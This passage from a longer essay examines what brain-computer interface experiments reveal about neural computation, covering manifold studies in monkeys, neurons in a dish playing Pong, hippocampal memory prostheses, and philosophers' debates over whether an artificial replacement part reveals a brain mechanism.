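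Humans contributed less as the programs improved. A free chess program on a laptop now plays far better than any person, and a person who overrules it is usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where the rules permit computer help, nearly all games between top players end in draws, so skilled humans have little opportunity to show an advantage. The big freestyle tournaments have died out, so nobody has measured exactly when human help stopped mattering, but it clearly mattered for perhaps ten or fifteen years.

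It may last longer in other work. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a doctor or an engineer also contributes goals and unwritten local knowledge. In the discussion of Bostrom's book in *SRG 4*, one reader objects that most of the superintelligence in a team of humans and AI would come from the AI. Another agrees, but replies that the team has no weak areas because the human covers whatever the AI does badly. If so, the human's contribution could remain essential for a while. But people can usually put goals and local knowledge into words, and a few sentences often convey a lot.

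Implants may also arrive too late to help. Neuralink first put its device in a person in January 2024, and it is now starting a pivotal trial for people with paralysis. A version for healthy users would need much stronger evidence of safety, since they have more to lose. If the period in which people working with AI outperform AI alone is as short in other fields as it was in chess, it could be over before many healthy people have an implant.

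## What have interface experiments shown about how brains compute?

The learning claim holds that implants might teach researchers how brains compute even if they never make a healthy person cleverer, and some good evidence now bears on it. Experiments with monkeys have shown that a brain region can't produce every pattern of activity on demand, but that it can learn to produce some new ones over days of practice. But no AI system in wide use seems to draw on these results. In the clearest case, researchers had used the idea in artificial neural networks for decades before anyone tested it in a brain.

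### The argument from working interfaces

The learning claim rests on an argument with three steps:

1. An interface works only if it uses signals that the brain itself relies on.
2. Engineers who build an interface and then improve it are therefore testing which signals matter.
3. Enough of these tests would tell engineers what to put into an intelligent machine and what to leave out.

If the argument worked, it would help to settle how much of the brain's detail a model needs, which Hanson and Byrnes dispute. Hanson's example of artificial ears is an early use of this reasoning, since people can follow speech through a device that leaves out most of the ear's physics. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) comes close to the conclusion by describing an understanding of the brain's pathways as key to advancing AI. In it, Aaron Batista, a bioengineer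 at the university, says that researchers can use the brain's mechanisms once they understand them. The uses he names are therapies, stroke rehabilitation and better interfaces.

The first step is the weakest, because an interface needs signals that carry information about what a person wants, and a signal can do so without having any effect. A mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its noise, but the engine doesn't need the noise to run. In the chip Jonas and Kording studied, a decoder could have estimated a pixel's brightness quite well from transistors with no direct role in setting it.

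Brains also adapt to interfaces. A 2024 review, *Closed-loop experiments and brain machine interfaces with multiphoton microscopy*, describes an experiment in which Hira and colleagues first trained mice to pull a lever for a reward. They then made the reward depend on the activity of one neuron in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When this neuron was unrelated to lever pulling, and so had previously played no part in earning rewards, the mice learned within 15 minutes to make it more active without pulling the lever.

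A working interface shows only that a signal is informative or that an animal can learn to control it. To find out what the brain relies on, researchers have to design experiments for that purpose.

### Why a closed loop is a better test than a recording

When a monkey reaches for a cup, thousands of neurons contribute to the movement, and researchers may record only a hundred of them. If the recorded activity changes as the monkey gets better at reaching, they can't easily tell whether the change caused the improvement, resulted from it or happened at the same time.

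An interface removes much of this doubt, because the experimenters write the rule that turns activity into movement. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out that the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input. The rest of the brain can move the cursor only by changing what those neurons do. The experimenters know exactly which patterns would bring the cursor to the target. They can also change the rule and study how the animal adjusts, as the Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) explains. They can even reward patterns that nobody has seen the animal produce.

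These experiments leave most of the brain unobserved. A closed loop can show what the recorded neurons can do, but not how other regions cause them to do it.

### What a monkey can learn in one session

Suppose two neurons receive the same input, so their firing rates r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> rise and fall together. If the cursor's speed to the right depends on r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>, a monkey can control it by raising or lowering both rates. If the experimenters switch to −(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>), she has to learn that the directions are reversed, but she can still steer with the activity she already produces. If they switch to r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>, she can steer only by changing one neuron's rate without the other's, which the shared input makes difficult.

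Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, carried out a much larger version of this test. Two rhesus monkeys with 96-electrode implants in the motor cortex moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. Each day the team used 85 to 91 "units", each made up of all the spikes that one electrode picked up. The firing rates at any moment can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The units tended to vary together, so the points did not spread through this whole space. Ten patterns accounted for most of the shared variation, and the paper calls the ten-dimensional space they span the intrinsic manifold.

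Their decoder worked in two stages. Leaving out a step that smooths the cursor's path, these were

z = Br and v = Az.

Here r is the list of firing rates. The table B converts r into z, the strengths of the ten shared patterns, and the table A converts z into v, the cursor's velocity. The team could disrupt the decoder by changing either table. A within-manifold change alters A, which gives the familiar patterns new effects on the cursor, like the reversed sign in the two-neuron example. An outside-manifold change alters B, so that good control requires the units to vary together in ways they normally don't.

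Each day began with a calibration, followed by 250 or 400 trials with a decoder that the monkey found easy to use. The team then changed the decoder without warning for 400 or 600 trials and finally restored the original for 200 more. They scored learning on a scale where 0 means no improvement after the change and 1 means complete recovery.

The monkeys regained good control in most of the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but their performance mostly stayed poor in the 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the original decoder returned after within-manifold changes, the monkeys were briefly clumsy with it, as people are when they have got used to something else. They weren't clumsy after outside-manifold changes, which also suggests that they had learned little or nothing in those sessions.

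Sadtler and colleagues controlled for several ordinary reasons the outside-manifold decoders might have been harder. They chose the two sets of decoders so that both caused equally bad performance at first, differed from the original by similar angles, and required similar changes in the direction of movement that each unit responded to most. The monkeys' hands barely moved under either set. The team left out sessions with fewer than 100 attempts, but most of those had outside-manifold decoders, so leaving them out probably didn't create the difference. The simplest remaining explanation is that the existing circuit makes some combinations of activity easy to produce and others very hard.

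The meaning of the number ten is less clear. The team's daily estimates of the best number of dimensions ranged from 4 to 16, and they don't claim to have found the true figure for the motor cortex. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* mentions that brain activity may look simple in these experiments because the tasks are simple. A monkey that only moves a cursor around a flat screen may not need many patterns. This is a good reason not to read much into the number, but it doesn't explain why the monkeys failed to produce new patterns when the task rewarded doing so.

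The monkeys were even less flexible than the manifold implies. A later study by the same laboratories found that they had recovered from within-manifold changes by keeping a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and associating those patterns with different movements. Making some of the patterns stronger would have improved their cursor control and kept the activity within the manifold, but the monkeys didn't do this. Fast learning, at least in this region, seems to consist largely of reusing existing activity patterns for new movements.

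Sadtler and colleagues suggest that something similar may apply to thought. Recombining familiar ideas might use patterns that the relevant brain areas already produce, while a really new idea might require patterns outside their manifolds. Their study of two monkeys steering a cursor provides little evidence for this.

### What changes over days

People learn new skills, so the limit can't be permanent. When monkeys in the same laboratories practised for several days with decoders that required unfamiliar activity, they began to produce patterns the researchers hadn't seen before. Because the researchers had written the decoder, they could work out how much each pattern moved the cursor, and they showed that the new patterns caused the improvement.

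In a separate study that followed monkeys for several weeks, changes shared by all the recorded neurons reduced the animals' errors in the first minutes and hours, while changes in individual neurons built up much more slowly. This fits simulations in which the connections determine the manifold, and producing a pattern outside it takes much larger changes in synaptic strength than producing one inside it.

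The difference in speed matters to anyone looking for update rules. A monkey that masters a new decoder in half an hour may not have changed many synapses in its motor cortex, because other regions could have started sending it different inputs. Researchers looking for an update rule in such a session might be studying forward dynamics by mistake. Learning that takes days is more promising but harder to follow, since electrodes drift and nobody can measure the synapses themselves while the monkey practises.

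Experiments in mice come a little closer to revealing an update rule. In Hira's experiment, other neurons changed along with the one that controlled the reward. Over the 15 minutes, those that happened to be active just before the reward became more active, and those active just after it became less so. Physical closeness to the controlling neuron had no such effect. The brain seems to reinforce whatever activity came shortly before a success. Reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from rewards, have used much the same rule for decades, so the finding is useful for understanding mice but hardly new to AI.

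A newer experiment follows more cells for longer. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), mice use the activity of one chosen neuron to move a spout towards their mouths, and have ten seconds to get it close enough to lick. A microscope records a median of 481 neurons around the chosen one. The researchers choose a different neuron at the start of each session and return to the same patch of cortex for up to eight days. They can therefore watch the same population adapt repeatedly as the controlling neuron changes, which is much more useful for finding an update rule than a single before-and-after comparison.

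### Can the activity run backwards?

The experiments described so far concern which patterns can occur, but computation also involves one pattern leading to the next. In the notation used earlier for emulation, a circuit's state follows x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). If the wiring largely fixes f, a circuit that normally passes through states A, B and C should be unable to pass through them in reverse order, even when the subject tries to make it do so.

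Batista, Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues tested this in monkeys, in a study that Emily Oby and others published in 2025. They first identified sequences of neural activity that occurred naturally in the motor cortex. They then used the interface to show the monkeys their own neural activity as the movement of a cursor, and rewarded them for making the cursor follow a different path, including the natural path in reverse. According to Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, the monkeys could not change the sequences even with this feedback and reward. Batista described changing them as nearly impossible for the animals.

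This is a stronger result than any number of recordings of natural sequences, because recordings would show only that the monkeys usually go one way. The researchers asked them to go the other way and found that they couldn't, or at least not soon. In a commentary titled *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Amy Orsborn (2025), who studies interfaces at the University of Washington, suggests that these sequences may both reflect and limit how the brain computes.

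The University of Pittsburgh is less careful when it compares neural activity to a roller coaster and says the activity follows "predefined computational paths". Yu claims only that the sequences are obligatory over one to two hours. Given the earlier results on practice, a week of training could well loosen them. The test also used a brain region that controls heavy limbs, where a smooth and repeatable sequence is useful. Activity in regions involved in planning or reasoning may be less constrained. An animal can also fail at a task because it never finds the right strategy, although the live feedback makes that less likely here.

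Showing that activity runs one way also doesn't establish that it computes something. Pecchia traces the idea that it might to the physicist John Hopfield. In the network Hopfield described in 1982, each memory is a stable pattern of activity. If the network starts from a damaged version of a memory, its connections drive it step by step towards the complete one, so following the path is the computation. The monkeys' brains behaved as such models predict, but the experiment doesn't reveal what the motor cortex computes as it moves along its path, or what rule its connections implement.

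The order of events is awkward for the learning claim. Yu says that the study "validates principles that researchers have brought out in neural network models for decades". The University of Pittsburgh goes further, saying that the theory laid the groundwork for AI models now in use. If so, engineers took the idea from a mathematical model and used it successfully for many years before anyone confirmed it in a monkey.

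### Neurons in a dish

*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) argues that cultured neurons are simpler and easier to control than a whole animal for studying basic network computations, because a culture has no attention or drives to confuse the results. Its activity is still varied and complex. In most hybrid systems built from cultures, the culture's spikes control a robot or a simulated body, and a computer stimulates the culture in response to what happens.

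Steve Potter's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built several of these systems and called the robotic ones "hybrots". One of them, Meart, used a culture of rat neurons to control a robotic arm that drew on paper. Software compared the arm's movement with the movement the researchers wanted and adjusted the stimulation accordingly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* (2025) describes this feedback and says the arm could draw in a desired direction, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), Potter says Meart never got past the stage of a scribbling toddler. In a later installation, Silent Barrage, rat neurons controlled a group of drawing robots, and video of the people looking at the robots triggered stimulation of the neurons.

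DeMarse and colleagues connected a culture of neurons to a flight simulator, assigning one stimulating electrode to the aircraft's pitch and another to its roll. After each pulse, software compared the culture's response with its original response and used the difference to correct the flight (*An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence*, 2023). Bursts of rapid stimulation changed the culture's synapses until the aircraft flew straight and level. A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, classifies this as learning.

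The neurons in a hybrot may do little of the computing. Warwick and colleagues made a wheeled robot that avoided obstacles. They searched a culture of neurons for a pair of electrodes where a pulse at one reliably produced a response at the other. When the robot approached a wall, a sensor triggered a pulse at the first electrode, and the response at the second made the robot turn. The neurons passed on a signal, which a wire would have done more reliably. The engineers supplied the goal, the sensor and the connection between the response and the turn. The robot therefore shows that neurons can conduct a signal in a controlled way, which was already known.

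Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) made a larger claim in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that develops computers containing living neurons. His team placed roughly a million cortical cells on each grid of electrodes, some from embryonic rodents and some grown from human stem cells, and connected them to a simple version of the video game *Pong*. According to *Playing Brains* (2023), a paper on the ethics of the experiment, the team chose one region of the grid as the sensory area, where stimulation indicated the ball's position. Activity in other regions moved the paddle.

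Points and fruit juice don't work as rewards for a cell culture, so the team based its feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that nervous systems act in ways that make their input more predictable. The cells received a short, regular stimulus after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. Rallies became longer during a 20-minute session in cultures with this feedback, but not in cultures that played without feedback.

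Most of the controversy was over the word "sentience". The team defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition that doesn't require feelings. About thirty neuroscientists replied in the same journal in 2023 that the experiment gave no grounds for claims of sentience or intelligence. They were right about sentience, because most readers will assume that a sentient culture has experiences, whatever the paper's definition. A better question is whether the cultures learned. The comparison with cultures that received no feedback is decent evidence that feedback changed behaviour. But the gains were small, the rallies remained short, and stimulation could have shifted the cells' activity in a way that happened to help the paddle hit the ball. That would be a kind of plasticity, but it wouldn't be evidence that the free energy principle explains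 how brains pursue goals.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), a later paper from Kagan's group, reports that the cultures improved more than reinforcement-learning programs when both had only as much play as a culture gets in a session. The result matters only where experience is scarce, because a program can play millions of games overnight and become almost unbeatable. Even then, one line of code that makes the paddle follow the ball produces a better player, so the hybrid claim has clearly failed so far.

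People need far fewer examples to learn than most AI systems do. If neurons grown in a dish share some of that ability, researchers could look for the learning rule responsible in a system they can stimulate, drug and take apart. Nobody has extracted such a rule from the neuron cultures connected to *Pong*.

### The objection from decoders

The best objection to the argument from working interfaces is that engineers have kept improving interfaces without finding out how brains compute. A decoder needs only a statistical relationship between the recorded activity and what the person is trying to do, not an explanation of why it holds.

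In *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) place decoders on a spectrum. At one end, engineers use increasingly complex algorithms to imitate the natural relationship between neural activity and movement, while at the other they rely mostly on the animal to learn how to operate the decoder. Either way, engineers can build a working device without knowing how the motor cortex prepares a movement.

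Recent progress fits this objection well. Neuralink's longer-lasting decoders came from training on more data, and speech decoders use a language model. When the relationship between neural activity and movement changes from day to day, engineers can train a network on many days of data instead of finding out why it changes. The learning claim requires interfaces to help AI, but in all of these cases AI has improved the interfaces.

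The objection defeats the second step of the argument as it stands, because improving an interface often doesn't test how the brain works. It is much weaker against the monkey experiments. Sadtler and colleagues used an old, fairly simple decoder and implants with fewer than a tenth as many electrodes as Neuralink's, and they learned something by deliberately making the decoder worse. They had a hypothesis about the circuit, worked out which changes to the decoder would be easy or hard for the monkeys to learn if it were true, and tried both. A company that wants its customers to type faster has little reason to run such an experiment, so the industry's growth is a poor guide to how much people are learning about the brain.

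Researchers sometimes also try to explain brain activity by training an artificial network to reproduce recordings of it, then analyzing how the network does so. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses. But like any fitted model, the network may match the recordings using a mechanism that the brain doesn't have, so researchers would still need to test the hypothesis in the animal with an experiment for which rival mechanisms predict a different result.

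### Has any of this helped to build AI?

AI Impacts reports that in 2015 Potter found it difficult to think of any higher-level ideas in AI that had come from neuroscience, though he would have been glad to name some. He expected AI developers to borrow particular elements of neuroscience as they became available rather than wait for a complete understanding of the brain. One of his suggestions was to study delays. Engineers try to eliminate them, but the brain's delays evolved to suit the timing of the real world and may help it learn.

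Potter was perhaps too critical of his own field. The designers of convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, drew on recordings from the visual cortex of cats. But those recordings were made in the 1950s and 1960s with ordinary electrodes and no closed loop, so they support neuroscience in general, rather than interfaces in particular, as a source of ideas for AI.

The manifold experiments have led to work on artificial networks, mainly as a way to study brains. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), a simulated network performs the monkeys' task with eight targets, in some runs with its activity confined to a manifold. The researchers then change the decoder. The network makes larger errors after outside-manifold changes than after within-manifold ones, with or without the constraint. So a simple network with no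 ion channels, neuromodulators or cell types shows roughly the same weakness as the monkeys. This makes the monkey result more believable as a general fact about connected neurons, but less useful to an engineer who wants to know what brains have that artificial networks lack.

A better lead may come from what happens to an old skill when an animal learns a new one. Artificial networks often lose the first task when they train on a second, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys learn a new decoder and then return to the familiar one. The monkeys used the familiar decoder as well as before, but their neural activity had changed in a way that also suited the new decoder better. This can happen because a cursor's velocity has only two components. If neural activity can vary along ten dimensions, eight are free to change without affecting the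 cursor, and the brain can keep a trace of the new skill there. An engineer would want to know which update rule stores this trace without disrupting the old skill, but the recordings don't reveal it.

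## If an artificial part can replace a brain part, has its mechanism been found?

Often the mechanism hasn't been found, because an artificial part can do a brain part's job by a different method, and the brain around it can learn to make up for its faults. A successful replacement is still better evidence of the mechanism than a good decoder, because it shows that an animal can manage a task without the original part. The clearest example of a replacement comes from a fish. In people, the most advanced device of this kind assists a working hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories of events, without replacing any of it.

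### How the replacement test works

The philosophers Edoardo Datteri, in *The Epistemic Value of Brain–Machine Systems for the Study of the Brain* (2016), and Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain* (2013), both discuss an experiment on lampreys that Zelenin and colleagues published in 2000. A lamprey is an eel-like fish that keeps itself upright in moving water. Signals from its reticular neurons, in the brainstem, travel to spinal neurons that control its body. Zelenin's team wanted to know how the firing of the reticular neurons determines the way the fish rolls. They proceeded roughly as follows:

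1. They guessed a simple rule that turns the firing of the reticular neurons into a rolling movement.
2. They built an electromechanical device that followed the rule.
3. They put the natural pathway out of action and fixed the fish to a motorised platform, which the device tilted according to the firing of the reticular neurons.
4. They tipped the platform off balance and watched whether the fish could bring itself upright.

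The fish could, about as well as an intact lamprey, so the team concluded that the natural pathway follows the same rule.

The inference is attractive because it also indicates how much detail a model needs. If the fish balances just as well with the device, which had no ion channels or dendrites, those features matter for balance only through the rule they produce, and a modeller can leave them out. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a correct model connected through bad electrodes would also fail.

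Researchers could in principle repeat the test on one part after another, as in Moravec's imagined operation, until no living tissue was left. Suppose part i of a brain turns its inputs into outputs by a rule f<sub>i</sub>, and its replacement follows a rule g<sub>i</sub>. If g<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>i</sub> for every part, including how each rule changes with experience, and every replacement starts in the right state, the finished machine will do what the brain would have done. Even if each replacement only simulated its part and worked quite differently inside, the whole would still be an emulation at the level of those parts, because the same signals would pass between them.

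This approach lets researchers test each model in a working brain, which they can't do if they scan a dead brain and build everything at once. They therefore have a chance of finding a bad model before they have to look for it among thousands of others.

### The hippocampal prosthesis

Theodore Berger and Dong Song of the University of Southern California, with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler of Wake Forest University, have taken this idea furthest. Their device models the signaling from CA3 to CA1, two areas of the hippocampus. CA1 then passes memory-related signals on to other regions.

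Engineers know what a cursor decoder's output should be because the cursor is outside the brain. The team's *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (2014) points out that a device like theirs has both its input and its output inside the brain. It has to turn one group of neurons' spikes into spikes that another group can use, and nobody can look at a pattern in CA1 and say what it ought to mean. The team therefore fits the model to recordings from both groups, training it to predict one group's spikes from the other's.

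A review called *Memory Prosthesis* describes the model's parts. For each CA1 neuron, it calculates a quantity w that stands in for the cell's voltage:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + n(t).

Here u is the effect of recent spikes from CA3, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own spikes, and n is random noise. Whenever w reaches a threshold, the model produces a spike.

The hard part is u, because two spikes that arrive close together may have more or less effect than the sum of two separate ones. The model allows for this with Volterra kernels, a standard mathematical tool for systems whose response depends on the past. For a single CA3 neuron, leaving out a constant, they give

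u(t) = Σ k<sub>1</sub>(τ) x(t − τ) + Σ Σ k<sub>2</sub>(τ<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub>) x(t − τ<sub>1</sub>) x(t − τ<sub>2</sub>),

where x is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise. The kernel k<sub>1</sub> gives the effect of a spike that arrived τ milliseconds ago, and k<sub>2</sub> gives the extra effect of a pair. With many CA3 neurons the number of terms grows quickly, so the team sets most of them to zero. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026), this reduced the free parameters about tenfold without losing accuracy, and the model predicted CA1 spikes well in eight people with epilepsy.

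The model's terms are named after features of neuron physiology, but it contains no dendrites, receptors or map of synapses. It is fitted to predict recorded CA1 spikes from CA3 spikes, with everything between them left as a black box. The equations also have no update rule, so they describe how the hippocampus responds while a memory forms but not how its synapses change to keep the memory.

The team records from CA3, uses the model to predict how CA1 should respond, and delivers small pulses of current to CA1 in that pattern. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* explains that ordinary deep brain stimulation typically delivers a stereotyped train of pulses, whereas this device is meant to reproduce a specific neural signal.

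The rat experiments came closest to a real replacement. In the task, a rat presses one of two levers, waits, and then has to choose the other. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that rats with a chemical lesion between CA3 and CA1 succeeded less than 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With the device bridging the gap, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the model that replaced the damaged link captured what the task required. But CA3 and CA1 themselves were still alive, and the rats only had to remember which of two levers they had pressed.

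*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013) reports that stimulation patterns taken from some rats also improved memory when delivered to others. This is useful for engineering, because a device that works in many brains needs less fitting. But if another animal's pattern works, success doesn't show that the model has captured anything particular to the individual, which matters to anyone hoping to copy one.

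### Two trials in people

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports the first human trial. The patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus to help doctors locate the source of their epilepsy. They memorised images and later had to recognise them. While they looked at an image, the model calculated a pattern from their own neural activity, and the stimulator delivered it to CA1.

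Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that memory improved by 35% to 37% over baseline. Someone who normally recognised 50 images out of 100 would recognise about 68 with the system. Random stimulation left performance unchanged or made it worse, so the benefit probably didn't come from the current alone.

In these patients, however, CA3 still sent its usual signals to CA1, and the model added its pulses to them. Nobody removed or disabled anything, so the trial can't show whether the model could do the hippocampus's work by itself.

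The second, more ambitious trial tested whether a fixed pattern could help a person remember a particular kind of thing. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with 14 adults with epilepsy. They first recorded each patient's hippocampus during 150 trials with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They then derived one four-second pattern per category from these recordings, leaving out whatever the categories had in common.

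In the next stage, patients saw new pictures. Sometimes they received the pattern for the right category, sometimes one for a wrong category, and sometimes no stimulation. Five patients also received random pulses in some trials, which lowered their scores. Fifteen to twenty minutes after the session, the patients rated how familiar each picture looked, along with pictures they hadn't seen. The team then compared stimulated with unstimulated trials for each of the 67 combinations of patient and category.

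| Pattern delivered | Memory significantly better | Significantly worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Wrong category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

If the patterns carried the content of a category, the right pattern should help memory and the wrong one shouldn't. The results point in that direction, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Each comparison used only six or seven trials with the right pattern, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10%, so they would usually miss a real effect. At the usual 5% threshold, 67 comparisons would produce about three false positives in each row. Both rows have far more significant results than that, so the current probably did affect memory, although the chi-square test is unreliable with so few trials. The trial gives little reason to think that the patterns conveyed the content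 of a category such as "animal" or "tool".

The benefits occurred mainly in patients who already had memory problems and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six improved in at least one category, while none of the four patients with intact memory and stimulation on both sides did. The groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense if the device supports weak activity in a damaged system. Roeder and colleagues leave open whether the stimulation writes a memory code or reinforces an existing one.

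Fixed patterns are also further from a replacement than the 2018 method, because they don't respond to what CA3 is doing. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022), from the same laboratories, says that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output, not just bypass the damage. No device tested in people meets that standard. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), a May review, calls work on memory prostheses "still largely exploratory" because researchers don't fully understand how human memory works.

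A full replacement would require much more than improving the present device. A patient who had lost both hippocampi would have no CA1 left to stimulate. The model would have to take signals from the cortex, do the work of every area in between, and return signals the cortex could use. It would also have to store information, which the present model doesn't do.

### Building an emulator beside a living brain

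In *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017), the neurologist Mijail Serruya proposed a way to go from devices like this to emulation. The first step is the simplest possible artificial connection, in which a spike at one electrode triggers a pulse at another. Engineers could then let the strength of that connection change with use, as a synapse's does. Next they would put a module between the electrodes, made of simulated neurons, special chips or cultured tissue and designed to do the work of a particular brain region. With enough modules, joined as the regions are, the external system would become an early whole brain emulator.

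The modules would run alongside the patient's brain and exchange signals with it. Clinicians would try one design after another, keep those that changed the patient's perception or behaviour, and let the signals adjust the modules' synapses. Serruya expects the patient to gain a backup for damaged tissue, and the emulator to learn from a working brain until the emulator can operate independently.

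He estimates the smallest useful connection from the roughly 180 distinct areas of the cortex. Surgeons probably couldn't reach a third of them, and seven neurons per area can be enough to decode something useful, so the total is

180 × ⅔ × 7 = 840 neurons.

The implant would have to record from and stimulate the same cells for a lifetime, and the module would receive their spike counts every 50 to 100 milliseconds. Serruya thinks the best results would probably require thousands to tens of thousands of neurons, but not millions.

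These numbers may be reasonable for a medical device, but they are far from adequate for training an emulation. The module would receive signals from 840 neurons, about one in every hundred million in the brain. It also couldn't detect which of two neurons fired first within a 50-millisecond window, and some of the best-known rules for synaptic change depend on that order. Choosing modules by their effect on the patient creates another problem, because a module that helped by doing something no brain region does would still pass.

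Serruya doubts that higher brain functions would emerge from a digital simulation alone, and values digital modules mainly because engineers can easily change them, rather than for their fidelity. He also describes an earlier experiment in which lamprey nervous tissue, kept alive outside the animal, controlled a small robot. Researchers worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, and could then replace the tissue with hardware that calculated them. He warns that the equations might fit only the conditions in which the researchers had tested the tissue.

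### The same job by a different mechanism

The philosopher Carl Craver raised the main objection to the replacement test in *Prosthetic Models* (2010). He separated three ways in which a prosthesis can be right:

- It has affordance validity if it does the job that the lost part did for the larger system.
- It has phenomenal validity if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs as that part.
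- It has mechanistic validity if its own components and their organisation resemble the part's.

An artificial part can do the original's job without having the same inputs and outputs, and it can match those without working the same way inside. A monkey can feed itself with a robotic arm controlled by neurons that don't directly drive its real arm, so the robotic arm does the job with the wrong inputs. A heart-lung machine keeps a patient alive but doesn't work like a heart or lungs. Craver called this a blessing for engineers and "a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers". His similar argument about Berger's hippocampal device seems right. Better memory scores show that the device is useful, and accurate predictions of CA1 spikes go some way towards showing that its outputs are right, but neither result shows that its equations resemble what happens inside the cells.

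Datteri accepts Craver's logic but thinks it supports less scepticism than Craver claimed. The lamprey device received signals from the same neurons that normally drive the natural pathway, so its success in replacing that pathway was good evidence that it followed the same rule. Even when a match can't prove a proposed mechanism, it leaves that mechanism possible, and a clear mismatch can rule it out.

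His most useful reply is that the rule one part follows is a piece of a larger mechanism. Zelenin's team learned something about how a lamprey stays upright, but nothing about how the pathway's cells produce the rule it follows. Whether a replacement has revealed "the mechanism" therefore depends on the size of the part replaced. To learn how the pathway works, researchers would have to replace its neurons one at a time, and to learn how a neuron works, its channels or synapses.

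If an emulation only has to be accurate to the level of single neurons, artificial neurons with the right inputs, outputs and update rules would be enough, and Craver's objection would apply only to details the emulation can ignore. Replacing a whole hippocampus with one device would leave far more unknown. But the tests that would reveal the most are also the least practical. A surgeon can't swap single neurons in a living brain, and one faulty neuron among billions would rarely change behaviour enough for anyone to notice.

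### When the brain changes to suit the device

Datteri had raised a different worry in 2009, that the lamprey inference works only if the rest of the fish stays the same. If the fish's brain adapts to the device, the fish may balance well because it has learned to use a bad model. He therefore required that the living part undergo no plastic change.

Datteri mentions an experiment in which researchers scrambled the weights of a working decoder to see whether animals could adapt to it. A brain that can learn to use a deliberately wrong decoder can also compensate for a model's mistakes, which hides them from researchers. Zelenin's team tested their fish immediately, without training, which left little time for adaptation. In 2016, Datteri knew of no study other than Zelenin's that had used the method in full, though the rat experiment with the lesion between CA3 and CA1 comes close.

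The memory trials do fairly well by this standard because their benefits appeared within a session, before the patients had much chance to adapt. Roeder told Physics World in *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most interfaces leave the brain to work out what to do with the device, whereas his team tries to match what the brain already does. Their approach is therefore more informative about the brain, even though they have replaced little of it.

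Adaptation is an even bigger problem for replacing a whole brain in steps. Suppose surgeons replace a brain in a thousand steps, one part at a time. After the first step, 999 living parts can adjust to the artificial part's errors, but after the last, no living parts remain. A long run of successes might therefore be weak evidence that the final steps would work. The artificial parts could adjust to one another, but only if their builders had found the right update rules.

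Chirimuuta objects that Datteri's condition would rule out much of ordinary neuroscience. The changes that an interface causes in the brain are much like those of learning any new skill. Training an animal to tell faint patterns apart for a vision experiment also changes its brain before anyone records from it, and a slice of tissue in a dish may behave differently from the same cells in the animal.

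She also thinks that Craver and Datteri define the aim of neuroscience too narrowly. Researchers want to know the layout of a particular circuit, but also the principles that stay true while the circuit changes. She calls a model that captures these principles "organisationally valid". In one of her examples, monkeys learned to control a robotic arm through an interface. When they switched from a hand-held pole to the interface, many neurons in the motor cortex became less selective for the direction of movement, even while the monkeys were still moving their arms. The neurons grew more selective again as the monkeys improved. It was only because the brain changed that the researchers could infer that these neurons represent goals as well as the details of a limb's movement.

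Datteri replies that his condition applies only to replacement tests, where researchers draw conclusions about the part they have removed. In the monkey experiment, researchers were studying the brain connected to the device, so plasticity was part of what they wanted to observe. This largely settles the dispute, because plasticity undermines inferences about the removed part, and researchers can learn a good deal from interface experiments without making those inferences.

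But the principles that Chirimuuta cites are not detailed enough to serve as instructions for building a mind. They include the claims that many brain areas share control of a movement, that a single neuron carries too little information to control it, and that different groups of neurons can produce the same behaviour. These principles might roughly guide an engineer designing neuromorphic AI, but someone building an emulation needs the brain's actual rules and connections. The last principle makes these harder to infer, because it means that behaviour alone can't identify the circuit that produced it.

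### A substitute or a copy?

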